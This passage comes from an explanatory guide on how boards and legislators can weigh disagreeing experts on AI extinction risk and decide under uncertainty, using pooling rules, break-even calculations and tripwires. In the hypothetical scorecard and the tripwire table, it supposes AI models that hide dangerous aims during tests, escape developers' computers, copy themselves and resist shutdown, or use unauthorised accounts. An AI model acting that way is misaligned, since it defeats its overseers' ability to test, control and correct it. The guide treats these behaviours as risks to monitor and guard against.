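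In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) rejects the principle that dependent opinions add no evidence. He argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book of that name, explains the objection through meta-expertise, the ability to recognise who is an expert. A climate scientist who accepts a colleague's conclusion without checking it still adds evidence for it, because she chose that colleague's view over a rival's and is probably good at telling which colleagues are reliable.

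For example, suppose the director thinks a leading researcher is equally likely to be sound (right nine times in ten) or unsound (right half the time). If he makes a claim she thought was 10% likely to be true, her estimate should rise to about 21%. Now suppose a colleague decides to follow him, and such colleagues follow sound researchers 80% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time. Her estimate should rise to about 27%, even though the colleague never examined the question. More followers who each judged the leader for themselves would raise it further, but never above 50%, her estimate if she knew he was sound.

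So Coady is right that followers' agreement can count as evidence, but even a very large number of followers can only vouch for the leader. His point also fits Goldman's formula better than their dispute suggests, since a follower who chooses leaders well will agree with them more often when they are right.

Counting experts wouldn't settle much on the extinction question, even if every opinion were independent, because researchers' estimates vary so widely. Goldman thinks a layperson may be able to rely on the number of experts on each side when almost all of them agree. When opinion is more evenly divided, the layperson would need to know which side is more reliable and whose members think more independently, and usually doesn't.

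### Open letters

If ten signatures on the Center for AI Safety's statement were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, they would raise a 10% estimate to above 99.9%. Hardly anyone thinks ten signatures justify that much confidence, mainly because signatures aren't independent. People usually see the earlier names before they sign, often know the drafters, and some sign because a colleague they admire did. Organisers also tend to approach people who are likely to agree.

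A letter still shows the minimum number of people who will endorse a statement in public, which helps rebut the claim that only cranks hold a view. But signatories may come from the wrong field. Köhler's paper on nitrogen oxides accused epidemiologists of confusing correlation with causation. Its 113 co-signatories were mostly medical doctors, and treating patients doesn't make a doctor an authority on epidemiological statistics.

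A legislator who receives "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026, can examine it in the same way. She should separate its factual claims from its recommendations, because signing a recommendation partly reflects what the signatory wants. For each factual claim, she can look for signatories who work in the relevant field, who had independently argued for the claim before the letter appeared, or whose employers would have preferred them not to sign. Twenty such signatures could be better evidence than two thousand from people who signed after seeing a famous name. On Coady's reasoning, the signatures of those who followed others still count for something, provided they are competent to judge the people they followed.

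### Credentials and appraisals

Goldman regards a degree or a professional post as a form of agreement, because established experts have certified that the holder knows the field's methods and basic facts. Credentials are easy to check and useful for excluding impostors. They are much less useful in long-running disputes, where both sides usually have them. For example, Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences who lent his name to the campaign to cast doubt on climate science.

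Prizes and citations also reflect past work, often on a different question. Peter Duesberg was a famous virologist before he denied that a virus causes AIDS, as Grundmann recalls. Hinton's Nobel Prize is a good reason to listen to him on how neural networks learn, but a weaker reason to accept his estimate of the chance of extinction within thirty years, because the prize isn't given for forecasting.

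Grundmann proposes a simpler procedure. A layperson should identify the members of a properly working scientific community, then accept the view that the large majority of them share. This would have helped the German viewers, since a quick look at Wikipedia would have shown them which professor did research on the subject. It is less helpful for AI risk, because there is no consensus to accept. His conditions for a properly working science also include open competition and independence from outside motives. AI research only partly meets them, since much of the most advanced work happens inside companies that now publish less of it. The procedure should work better on narrower questions, such as whether a particular test reliably detects a particular capability.

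### Interests

Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, published in a medical journal in 1999. It found that 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of this gap may have an innocent explanation, such as companies funding studies of their most promising drugs, but the gap is large enough to justify asking who funded a study.

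Almost everyone in AI has some motive, and many people have conflicting ones. The table lists plausible motives, which are not findings about any individual.

| Speaker | Possible motives to warn | Possible motives to reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Executive of a frontier developer | A dangerous product sounds powerful; strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more | Sales, the share price, fear of lawsuits and regulation |
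| Safety researcher at a non-profit | Grants and donations depend on concern about the risk; so may book sales | Access to companies' models, a future job at one |
| Academic sceptic | Attention for a change of mind | Industry funding, a reputation built on calling the danger remote |
| Employee who resigned in protest | Publicity, a new career, a grievance | Shares still held, confidentiality agreements, future employers |

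Financial interests are the easiest to find, but concern for reputation may be harder to overcome. Someone who has spent ten years predicting doom, or mocking those who do, would find it humiliating to change her mind. Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole research community shares, because agreement among its members then looks like confirmation. For instance, a community that competes for funds can habitually overstate its evidence to outsiders. AI safety researchers could overstate the evidence of danger, and company researchers the evidence that their safeguards work well.

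A statement that goes against the speaker's interests is usually better evidence than one that serves them. Suppose a company's staff would publicly call a model safe 95% of the time if it was safe and 85% of the time if it wasn't, because their jobs depend on it. A reassurance is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe, while a warning is three times as likely if the model is unsafe (15% against 5%). A high risk estimate from a current employee such as Hubinger therefore deserves attention. But he also leads research whose importance depends on that danger, so his warning is not purely against his own interest.

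Coxon left Anthropic before he testified, and people who give up a job over a belief probably hold it sincerely, but they can still be wrong about the technology. Whatever the true risk, any large company will employ a few people who are exceptionally worried, and they are the most likely to resign and speak out. A council hears from them but not from colleagues who saw the same evidence and stayed, some for good reasons and others because they needed the income.

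A board can ask each expert to disclose employers, shares, grants and consulting fees, and to say what she would lose by changing her mind. A claim that serves an expert's interests may still be true, but it needs confirmation from somebody who doesn't share those interests, such as an outside laboratory that repeats a company's safety test.

### Track record

Goldman thinks track record may be the best evidence available to a layperson, because a prediction that only an expert could make, such as the date of an eclipse, is often one that anyone can later check.

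The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the most relevant record for AI risk. Its 169 participants made forecasts from June to October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, covering AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

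Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
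| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results have a common cause, the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models. An expert who anticipated it would do well on every row. The results are therefore weaker evidence for trusting the experts about extinction than four independent tests would be, which someone who shares their concern might overlook.

The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did in green technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts may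 have been more accurate about AI because they understood it better. Or specialists may tend to expect rapid progress in their own technology, and the AI specialists happened to be right.

Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly at the 3rd percentile. A director who distrusts all the experts should therefore hesitate before relying on her own hunch. However, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change will also be right about human extinction every year until the year it happens, so its success doesn't show that the risk is low.

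Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views about risk by 2100, so neither sceptics nor concerned experts can claim that the better forecasters tended to agree with them. The next set of questions resolves in 2030, and the results may show whether accuracy over eight years is more closely related to beliefs about the long run.

Even perfect records of experts' predictions can mislead when experts listen to one another. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated communities of scientists trying to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In every round, each scientist tossed the coin once and then shifted towards the views of the colleagues with the best prediction records, which everyone could see. These communities became less accurate than ones whose members worked alone, and their most trusted scientists were much less likely to be the most accurate. A few scientists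 were lucky early on, the rest moved towards their views, and soon everyone's predictions were so similar that the records no longer distinguished good judges from bad ones.

Accuracy improved greatly when the simulated scientists waited for 50 rounds before listening to anyone. Real AI research is far more complicated than a coin, so the simulation only shows that the problem can occur. The result is still a reason not to rely on somebody who made one famous correct prediction, especially if much of the field now repeats her views. It also weakens Coady's defence of counting experts, because experts who all chose their leader after an early success may have chosen someone who was just lucky.

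A witness's record of predictions is useful only if the predictions had dates and probabilities and someone else chose which ones to examine. Many prominent people in the AI debate have made too few such predictions to score. A board should leave the entry blank for these people rather than treat a missing record as a bad one.

### Whether a non-specialist can use these tests

Levy accepts that the five kinds of evidence are relevant but thinks it takes expertise to use them well. For example, scientists have to rely on colleagues for data, methods and theories, and only someone who knows the field can tell when that reliance has become herd behaviour. Every side has interests, and it takes knowledge to tell which interests have distorted the research. Experts even dispute whether past predictions succeeded. A novice who settles such questions for herself is trespassing too, and her judgement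 is at least as unreliable as an expert's judgement outside their own field.

People who reject climate science also look at credentials, funding and agreement, but they learn about these from sources they already trust. Levy therefore thinks these criteria only extend trust from familiar sources to new ones, and won't help anyone who starts out trusting the wrong sources. He would rather change the environment in which people choose whom to trust. Societies developed laws, trade associations and stock exchanges when buyers could no longer know every seller personally, and he thinks we urgently need equivalents that make reliable experts easier to recognise.

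One reply to Levy is that a board doesn't need everything he says it lacks. He concedes that a reminder to check an expert's finances or support can help people whose basic trust is sound, and most directors trust universities and scientific journals to some extent. Grundmann, writing before Levy and not in answer to him, gives an example in which a few minutes online would have been enough. Levy could fairly respond that this would have worked only for viewers who trusted Wikipedia and mainstream science, but most boards do trust them.

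He also acknowledges that choosing between two answers may take less expertise than producing one, because the novice can build on whatever the experts agree about. Looking for cruxes builds on that agreement. A non-specialist can find out whether two laboratories ran separate experiments, or pay a specialist to find out, even if she can't judge whether the whole field of AI safety suffers from groupthink. The specialist must be trustworthy too, but one whom both sides accept is easier to find for a narrow question than for the whole dispute.

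Resolved forecasts are harder for Levy to dismiss, since anyone can look up whether an AI system reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. He says that disputes with such clear records tend not to last, because people have already used the records to settle them. The AI dispute has lasted because its clear records concern capabilities and are barely relevant to extinction. Levy's objection is therefore strong when a board wants to choose between two serious experts on P(doom), but much weaker when it wants to rule out a poor witness or check one step of an argument.

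### A scorecard for two witnesses

In a hypothetical case, a legislative committee is considering whether to require outside tests before a developer releases a new model. It asks two witnesses how likely people are to permanently lose control of an AI system by 2040 if the law doesn't change. Lind, who tested models at a frontier developer until she resigned last spring, says 20%. Doyle, a professor of computer security, says 1%.

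| Evidence | Lind | Doyle | Effect on weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Has tested models for hidden behaviour; no work on security | Has attacked and defended large computer systems; has never trained a large model | Lind on how models behave, Doyle on whether one could escape |
| Arguments | Answered all four written objections, one of them with results nobody else can see | Answered three; ignored the one about models that behave well only during tests | Slightly favours Lind on tests |
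| Agreement | 600 people signed the same open letter; two of them had reached her view through their own experiments | Five colleagues agree, three of them his former students | About even, with two clearly independent supporters each |
| Credentials | Former colleagues rate her highly; few publications, because her employer kept the work secret | Two major prizes for network security | Favours Doyle, on security only |
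| Interests | Gave up a good salary; her new employer's donors are worried about AI | AI companies fund a third of his laboratory; he has called the danger remote for years | Neither |
| Track record | In 2022 gave AI a 30% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, but also expected AI to cause a major blackout by 2024 | Gave the gold 3%; expected no blackout | Lind on capabilities, Doyle on harm, with one forecast each |

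Adding up the rows would be a mistake because some of them overlap and they don't all concern the same part of the question. For example, the same colleagues may supply both the agreement and the good reputation. The committee would do better to ask both witnesses to split their estimates into three steps, estimating each step on the assumption that the previous one has happened.

| Step | Lind | Doyle |
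|---|---|---|
| A model with dangerous aims passes its developer's tests | 50% | 20% |
| It gets out of the developer's computers | 80% | 25% |
| People never regain control | 50% | 20% |
| All three | 20% | 1% |

The scorecard gives the committee some reason to lean towards Lind on the first step and Doyle on the second. If it used only Lind's figure for the first step and only Doyle's for the second, which is cruder than weighting both experts' figures, the chance of reaching the third step would be 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5%. The overall risk would then be 2.5% with Doyle's figure for the third step and about 6% with Lind's.

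The scorecard can't help with that third step, because neither witness has studied how governments and companies recover from a disaster or has a record of forecasting it. The committee could call someone who knows how electricity grids and banks have recovered from attacks, though none of those attacks involved an opponent that could outthink the people responding to it. If the committee has to vote before hearing from such an expert, it needs a policy it would defend at both 2.5% and 6%.

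## Choosing what to do while the disagreement remains

The committee that heard Lind and Doyle had two defensible estimates, 2.5% and 6%. Many boards will face a far wider gap between their experts, with no time to close it. They can combine the estimates into one, or check whether their decision would be the same across the whole range. Checking is usually easier, but most people's instinct is to average, and the result can depend heavily on the method they use.

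### Combining the estimates

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned group finished with a median of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%. A board that wants a single number could combine these medians using any of several rules.

The arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, is about 10%. With only two estimates there is no middle one to serve as the median, so the usual convention, which *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) follows, is to average them, and the answer is again 10%. The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The board converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the square root (the cube root for three experts, and so on) and converts the result back. For two estimates *p* and *q*,

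pooled odds = √[ *p*/(1 − *p*) × *q*/(1 − *q*) ].

A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. The square root of their product is about 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%, while the simple average of the two probabilities is about 10%. Two boards could therefore hear the same experts, weight them equally and reach estimates that differ by a factor of almost six.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the right rule for combining experts' estimates depends on how the estimates are related. If one expert's view is correct and nobody can tell whose, the right rule is the arithmetic mean, weighted by each expert's chance of being right. The geometric mean of odds is right if, for example, both experts are reporting the same evidence.

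If the experts have different evidence, any kind of average of their estimates can be wrong. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin that may be biased to any degree. Two people each start at 50% for heads, see one toss land heads and move to 67%. The right combined estimate is still 67% if they saw the same toss, but 75% if they saw different tosses. Forecasters often allow for this by moving a pooled estimate further from 50%, which they call extremizing. Extremizing would probably be a mistake for AI risk, because the experts have mostly read the same papers and watched the same incidents.

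Combining separate evidence correctly also requires knowing the experts' starting estimates. If 20% and 0.12% came from independent evidence and a shared starting estimate of 50%, the combined figure would be 0.03%. With a shared starting estimate of 1%, it would be 2.9%. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration had no shared starting estimate, and their different assumptions about how fast the world changes were part of the dispute.

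That makes their dispute fairly close to the case where one of two pictures is right, which favours the arithmetic mean. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on an online forum, adds an argument from decisions. If a director gives each of the two experts an even chance of being right, her expected loss should be the average of theirs, and only the arithmetic mean of the probabilities produces it. The geometric mean can also give inconsistent answers. In the post's example, three experts judge three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, so the total is about 97.5% instead of 100%.

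A commenter replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like a very good investment. Another commenter pointed out that the tenth person is sometimes the only one who has looked up the answer. Very low estimates affect the geometric mean of odds much more than the arithmetic mean. If the sceptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 1.7% to 0.5%, while the arithmetic mean would still be about 10%. If one expert says zero, the geometric result is zero, however worried everyone else is.

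Tests on real forecasts tend to favour the geometric mean of odds, but not by much. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) found that an extremized version was more accurate than other common rules on predictions from over 1,300 people. Commenters under the forum post reported that averaging log-odds, which is the same rule as the geometric mean of odds, and taking the median both beat the arithmetic mean on Metaculus, a forecasting website. For AI systems' forecasts, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found no consistent advantage over the arithmetic mean. *ForecastBench* (2024) found geometric rules and the median almost tied, with error scores of 0.194 and 0.197 and a margin of error far larger than the gap. In the 2022 tournament, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one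 standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

All these tests used questions with known answers, on which the rules often give nearly the same result. For estimates of 30% and 80%, the arithmetic mean is 55% and the geometric mean of odds is 57%. The tests therefore provide little evidence about which rule to use when one expert's figure is more than 160 times the other's.

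Roger Cooke's method weights experts by how well they do on test questions, instead of counting them equally. Each expert gives ranges for about ten quantities in her own field whose true values she doesn't know but the organisers do or soon will. Her score is higher if the true values fall inside her ranges as often as she claimed, and if the ranges are narrow. Experts below a threshold of accuracy get no weight. Testing is worthwhile because fewer than a third of individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert elicitation*).

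*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) set the weights with most of the test questions in those 33 studies and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the studies, mainly because their ranges were about twice as informative, though somewhat less accurate. Cooke invented the method, but other researchers have also found an advantage, though not always a significant one. Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI risk, since short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to views on extinction. The method is better suited to narrower quantities, such as how often a supplier's system will fail.

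| Rule | Result for 20% and 0.12% | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | One expert is right and nobody knows which | One careless high estimate can dominate |
| Median | 10% | A large group with a few careless members | It can hide a split into two camps |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | Many forecasters judging the same evidence | One careless low estimate can dominate |
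| Performance weights | 5% if the sceptics earn three-quarters of the weight, 15% if the concerned group does | Technical quantities with good test questions | Hardly any test questions bear on extinction |

A board should keep the range of estimates when sensible rules for combining them would lead to different decisions, because a single figure would hide the choice of rule. It should also keep the range when the experts fall into two camps. Almost nobody in the adversarial collaboration defended 10%, and a board that plans for 10% may be badly prepared for either future the experts described. Pooling makes more sense when the board has many forecasts of the same event and no reason to trust some forecasters more than others.

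### Whether the decision depends on the dispute

The break-even probability is the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. If a precaution costs *C* and cuts the chance of a loss *L* by a fraction *r*, its break-even probability is

*C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a hospital group is considering a safeguard that stops its AI agents from copying patient records without a person's approval. It costs $2 million for five years and would cut the chance of a $500 million data breach in that time by 40%. The safeguard breaks even if the chance of a breach without it is 2 / (0.4 × 500), or 1%.

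One adviser puts the chance of the breach at 0.2% and another at 10%, so they disagree about buying the safeguard. If a simpler version works equally well and costs $200,000, the break-even probability falls to 0.1% and both advisers would buy it. At $25 million, the break-even probability is 12.5% and neither would buy it. The board may therefore make more progress by asking the supplier for a cheaper version than by commissioning a third opinion on the risk.

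Pooling the advisers' estimates gives 5.1% with the arithmetic mean and about 1.5% with the geometric mean of odds. Both are above 1%, so a board that pools would buy the $2 million safeguard under either rule. The choice of rule would change the decision only if the safeguard cost between about $3 million and $10 million.

A legislature can compare break-even points too, even when it can't express them in dollars. Suppose a testing law's supporters would pass it at any risk above 1%, and its opponents only at a risk above 10%. Learning whether the risk is 2.5% or 6% wouldn't change either side's vote. Their thresholds differ because they disagree about how much the law would help, what it would cost, or how much cost is worth bearing, so they should spend the hearing on that.

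The formula has two weak points. It assumes that a $500 million loss is exactly 250 times as bad as a $2 million one. If the larger loss would force a hospital group to close, it is worse than that, so the true break-even is below 1%. The 40% reduction is also often a guess, or comes from the company selling the safeguard. If the real reduction is only 10%, the break-even is 4%.

### Rules for deciding

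When the safeguard's price falls between the advisers' break-even prices, the board needs a rule for choosing. An expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by their probabilities. If the 0.2% adviser is right, the $2 million safeguard prevents an expected loss of $0.4 million, so buying it wastes $1.6 million on average. If the 10% adviser is right, it prevents an expected loss of $20 million, so declining it costs the group an average of $18 million net.

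To maximise expected value, the board has to estimate how likely each adviser is to be right, but a rough estimate is enough here. Buying is better if the chance that the 10% adviser is right exceeds 1.6 / (1.6 + 18), or about 8%. Directors who disagree about whether that chance is 20% or 80% can therefore still agree to buy.

Some people think that a board with no basis for such weights shouldn't invent them. It could instead use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. The choice then depends on what counts as a result. If a result is the expected cost on either adviser's figures, the board should buy the safeguard, because the worst expected cost is $32 million with it and $50 million without it. If a result is what actually happens, the board should not buy it, because the breach could occur either way, and the group would lose $502 million with the safeguard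 and $500 million without it. Under this second reading, maximin rules out every precaution that costs money and can fail, which can't be what a cautious board wants.

Under minimax regret, a decision-maker chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have been.

| | Expected cost if 0.2% is right | Expected cost if 10% is right | Largest regret |
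|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | $2.6 million (regret $1.6 million) | $32 million (no regret) | $1.6 million |
| Decline | $1 million (no regret) | $50 million (regret $18 million) | $18 million |

The board should buy, because buying wrongly costs $1.6 million in expectation and declining wrongly costs $18 million. This answer is sensible and needs no weights. But the rule counts every listed adviser's estimate in full, so whoever draws up the list has a lot of power. Suppose the safeguard costs $50 million, so both advisers would decline it. If someone then adds a third adviser who puts the risk at 50%, the largest regret from declining becomes $50 million and the largest regret from buying is $49.6 million. The rule now recommends buying, even if nobody else believes the third adviser.

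In robust decision-making, analysts test each option against many combinations of assumptions, look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, and describe the conditions in which it fails. For the $2 million safeguard, the break-even probability is 1% on the original assumptions. It rises to 4% if the safeguard cuts the risk by only 10%, 5% if the breach would cost $100 million instead of $500 million, and 20% if both are true. At the higher adviser's estimate of 10%, buying the safeguard is still worthwhile in every case except the last. The board now knows that its decision could fail because of the safeguard's effect and the size of the loss as well as the disputed probability, and it can have the safeguard tested. The procedure takes staff time, and someone still has to decide what "tolerably well" means.

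For a decision of this size, a board could reasonably start with the break-even calculation and use the other rules as checks. If expected value and minimax regret lead to different choices, the board should record in its minutes which one it followed and why.

### Arguments for and against precaution

The case for precaution is strongest when a mistake is permanent. A country that regulates AI too strictly can amend the law and recover most of what it lost, but extinction is irreversible, which is Yampolskiy's point about having no second chance. It would also kill billions of people who never agreed to the risk and might gain little from it.

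Opponents reply that precautions carry their own risks. A strict rule in one country could let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Some versions of the precautionary principle would forbid any activity until its makers prove it safe. Nobody can prove that banning a technology is safe either, so anyone who applied that principle consistently could neither allow AI nor ban it. Milder versions only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Hardly anyone disputes that, but it doesn't help a legislator decide how much to spend.

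Legislators can at least estimate the harm that delaying advanced AI could do. Around 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives as it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by 6 million / 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance by almost 0.4 points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction, and someone who thinks the delay would help careless developers catch up might expect no reduction at all. For the sceptics, who put the whole risk at 0.12%, even a 0.075-point reduction is a lot to expect from one year's delay, because it would remove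 more than half of the risk.

Economists have tried to work out how much risk would be acceptable. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine a benevolent planner who can either stop AI from taking control of the economy or let it take over. If the planner stops it, consumption grows at 1.75% a year. If AI takes over and its goals fit human interests, consumption grows at 30% a year, but if they don't, everyone dies immediately. The acceptable level of risk depends overwhelmingly on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

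| Risk aversion | Highest chance of extinction the planner would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

The figures assume that the planner discounts the future at 3% a year. At values above 1, the benefit of getting richer has a ceiling, so even enormous wealth can't make up for much risk of losing everything. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which is in line with most estimates from individual behaviour.

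In a rough comparison using the adversarial collaboration's estimates, the planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would go ahead on the sceptics' 0.12% but not on the pooled 1.7% or 10%. At a risk aversion of 1, the planner would go ahead even on the concerned group's 20%. A modest change in one assumption about values therefore matters as much as the whole dispute between the two groups. Growiec and Prettner urge caution, since nobody knows whether people's attitude to swings in their own consumption is any guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Their planner must also choose permanently between AI control and none, whereas a legislature can usually wait.

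They also calculate what the planner would pay for safety. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because consumption in the model grows at 30% a year, so the sacrifice amounts to staying about seven years behind on the same path. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They may well be right, but the calculation assumes that the money removes the risk completely. Before voting for a budget, a legislator would need an estimate of how much the research programmes now on offer would achieve, which the calculation doesn't provide.

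Very small probabilities cause a different problem. Suppose a campaigner claims that a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity, and that 10 quadrillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. The expected benefit is 10 million lives, more than almost any ordinary programme could offer. The campaigner could justify any budget by claiming a larger future population, and nobody could check the one-in-a-billion figure. Most people think this reasoning is flawed, but they disagree about why.

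One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but any threshold is arbitrary, and a thousand risks that each fall just below it could add up to a serious one. Another is to cap how much value a future can have. This makes the campaigner's argument fail, but it also means caring hardly at all about whether a very good future becomes better still. A legislator can also insist on evidence for the mechanism before she multiplies a probability by the stakes, because the wording of a question can change people's answers about tiny risks by factors of thousands.

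Most of the AI dispute is about larger probabilities than these. Even the sceptics' 0.12% is about one in 830, and few governments would ignore that chance of losing their whole population. The numbers become tiny when someone estimates how much a single decision changes the risk. A city council's bill, for example, might lower the global risk by one part in a billion, if at all. The council would then do better to judge the bill by its local benefits and by whether larger legislatures are likely to copy it.

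### Who may accept a risk of extinction

A company can estimate the cost of a data breach because it will survive to pay the fines and compensate patients, and an insurer can cover part of the loss. After extinction, there would be no one to compensate and no insurer to pay. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, however many other people are harmed.

Suppose a frontier developer is worth $1 trillion and a training run has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The shareholders' expected financial loss is $10 billion. If the run is expected to add $50 billion to the company's value, it makes sense as an ordinary business decision. But a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths is an expected 80 million deaths. Even at $100,000 per life, far less than rich countries use when they assess safety rules, the expected loss would be $8 trillion, or 800 times the shareholders' expected loss.

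The $8 trillion isn't the right price either. Governments base such values on what people will pay to reduce small risks to their own lives when others will live on, and no market or survey has ever revealed a price for human extinction. Growiec and Prettner point out that people may reasonably accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of extinction, since people who die can leave children behind, which is impossible if everyone dies.

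Directors of a frontier developer therefore have no authority to accept the risk on other people's behalf, even if they judge it correctly. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and chief executives will take the gamble for everyone, and that their careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. Competition may also push them to take it. Public institutions should set the limit on acceptable risk, and developers should have to show that they are within it. Elected legislatures have the best claim to set the limit, but each represents only a fraction of the people at risk, so there is also a case for agreements between countries. Legislatures should get better advice if critics object that they are slow, poorly informed and open to lobbying, since the companies' better information doesn't give them anyone's consent.

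The hospital group's board can leave human extinction out of its calculation, since its choices don't affect how likely it is. The board can count the breach as the group's own loss, as long as it includes the harm to patients.

### Keeping options open

Decision-makers who can't settle a dispute can often commit in stages. A buyer can give an AI agent access to one department's records before the others, or sign a six-month contract with a right to leave instead of a three-year one. A developer can release a model to a few hundred testers first. A legislature can require companies to report incidents now and make stricter duties depend on a later vote.

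Boards that postpone a decision "until the science is clearer" often lose protection while waiting for information that won't arrive in time. Suppose, in the hospital example, that a security firm offers to find out which adviser is right for $200,000, and the board thinks each is equally likely to be. Buying the $2 million safeguard at once has an expected net benefit of (18 − 1.6) / 2, or $8.2 million. If the test were instant, the group would buy the safeguard only when it was worth it, and the expected benefit would be 18/2 − 0.2, or $8.8 million. But if the risk is spread evenly over the five years, each year of waiting costs an expected $2 million in protection, so the test is worthwhile only if its results arrive within about three and a half months. Real tests are rarely so conclusive, so their results would have to arrive even sooner.

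A tripwire is an observable event, named in advance, that triggers a review or a set action. People committed to a plan are good at explaining away bad news, and agreeing on the response beforehand makes this harder. The board should write down what counts as the event, who watches for it and what happens next. These three examples don't require a director to understand how the models work.

| Event | Who watches | Response |
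|---|---|---|
| An AI agent uses an account or opens a system that the company hasn't authorised it to use | Head of security, from access logs | Suspend the agent that day; report to the board within a week |
| The supplier or a government body confirms that a model the company uses attacked an outside organisation | General counsel | Remove the model's access to sensitive records until an outside reviewer approves its return |
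| A named independent tester reports that a model can copy itself to outside computers and resist shutdown, under wording agreed in advance | Chair of the risk committee | Reopen the AI strategy within 30 days and ask both advisers for new estimates |

A tripwire helps with a decision only if it could move the board's estimate across the break-even. Suppose the board puts the chance of the breach at 5%. It expects an early warning in 80% of the cases where a breach is coming and a false alarm in 10% of the others. A warning would raise the estimate to about 30%, and the absence of one would lower it to about 1.2%. Both are above the 1% break-even for the $2 million safeguard, so the group should buy that one now. For a second safeguard that costs $10 million and also cuts the risk by 40%, the break-even is 5%. The tripwire is useful for that decision, because the group should buy the second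 safeguard only if a warning comes.

The board should also set a date in advance, two years out, to review its restrictions, because otherwise its precautions can only grow. If there has been no warning by then and the tests were good enough to catch one, the board should consider relaxing the restrictions.

Tripwires are least reliable for the danger that worries people like Lind most, a model that behaves well whenever someone is testing it. If dangerous models would trigger a tripwire 15% of the time and safe ones 10%, a test that doesn't trigger it lowers a 5% estimate that the model is dangerous only to 4.7%. Some catastrophes might also come without enough warning to act. For those, a frontier developer or its regulator has to require good evidence of safety before the dangerous step.

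Commercial pressure is a more ordinary weakness, because whoever has to suspend a profitable system will be tempted to decide that the event wasn't quite the one the board meant. The board can make this harder by requiring that, once the event has happened, only a board vote with reasons recorded in the minutes can cancel the response.

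## Describing national AI regimes on the same terms

The hospital group in the earlier example could decide for itself whether to buy a safeguard. On some questions the law decides instead, and it differs a good deal from place to place. A director who asks how two countries regulate AI may well get a statute for one and a bill or a press release for the other. Her staff can make the answers comparable by asking the same eight questions about each regime:

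1. Whom does it cover: developers, sellers, or organisations that use AI?
2. What triggers a duty, such as the size of a model, the purpose of a system or an accident?
3. What must those people then do?
4. From what date?
5. Who enforces it?
6. What is the highest penalty?
7. Does it apply to foreign firms?
8. Does it bind anyone, or is it a proposal, guidance or a promise?

Asking the last question first saves time, because nobody can enforce a proposal. The second question is the easiest to skip, but a company can fall within a law's general scope and still have no duties under it because its model is too small or its product has a different purpose.

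### Seven jurisdictions in one table

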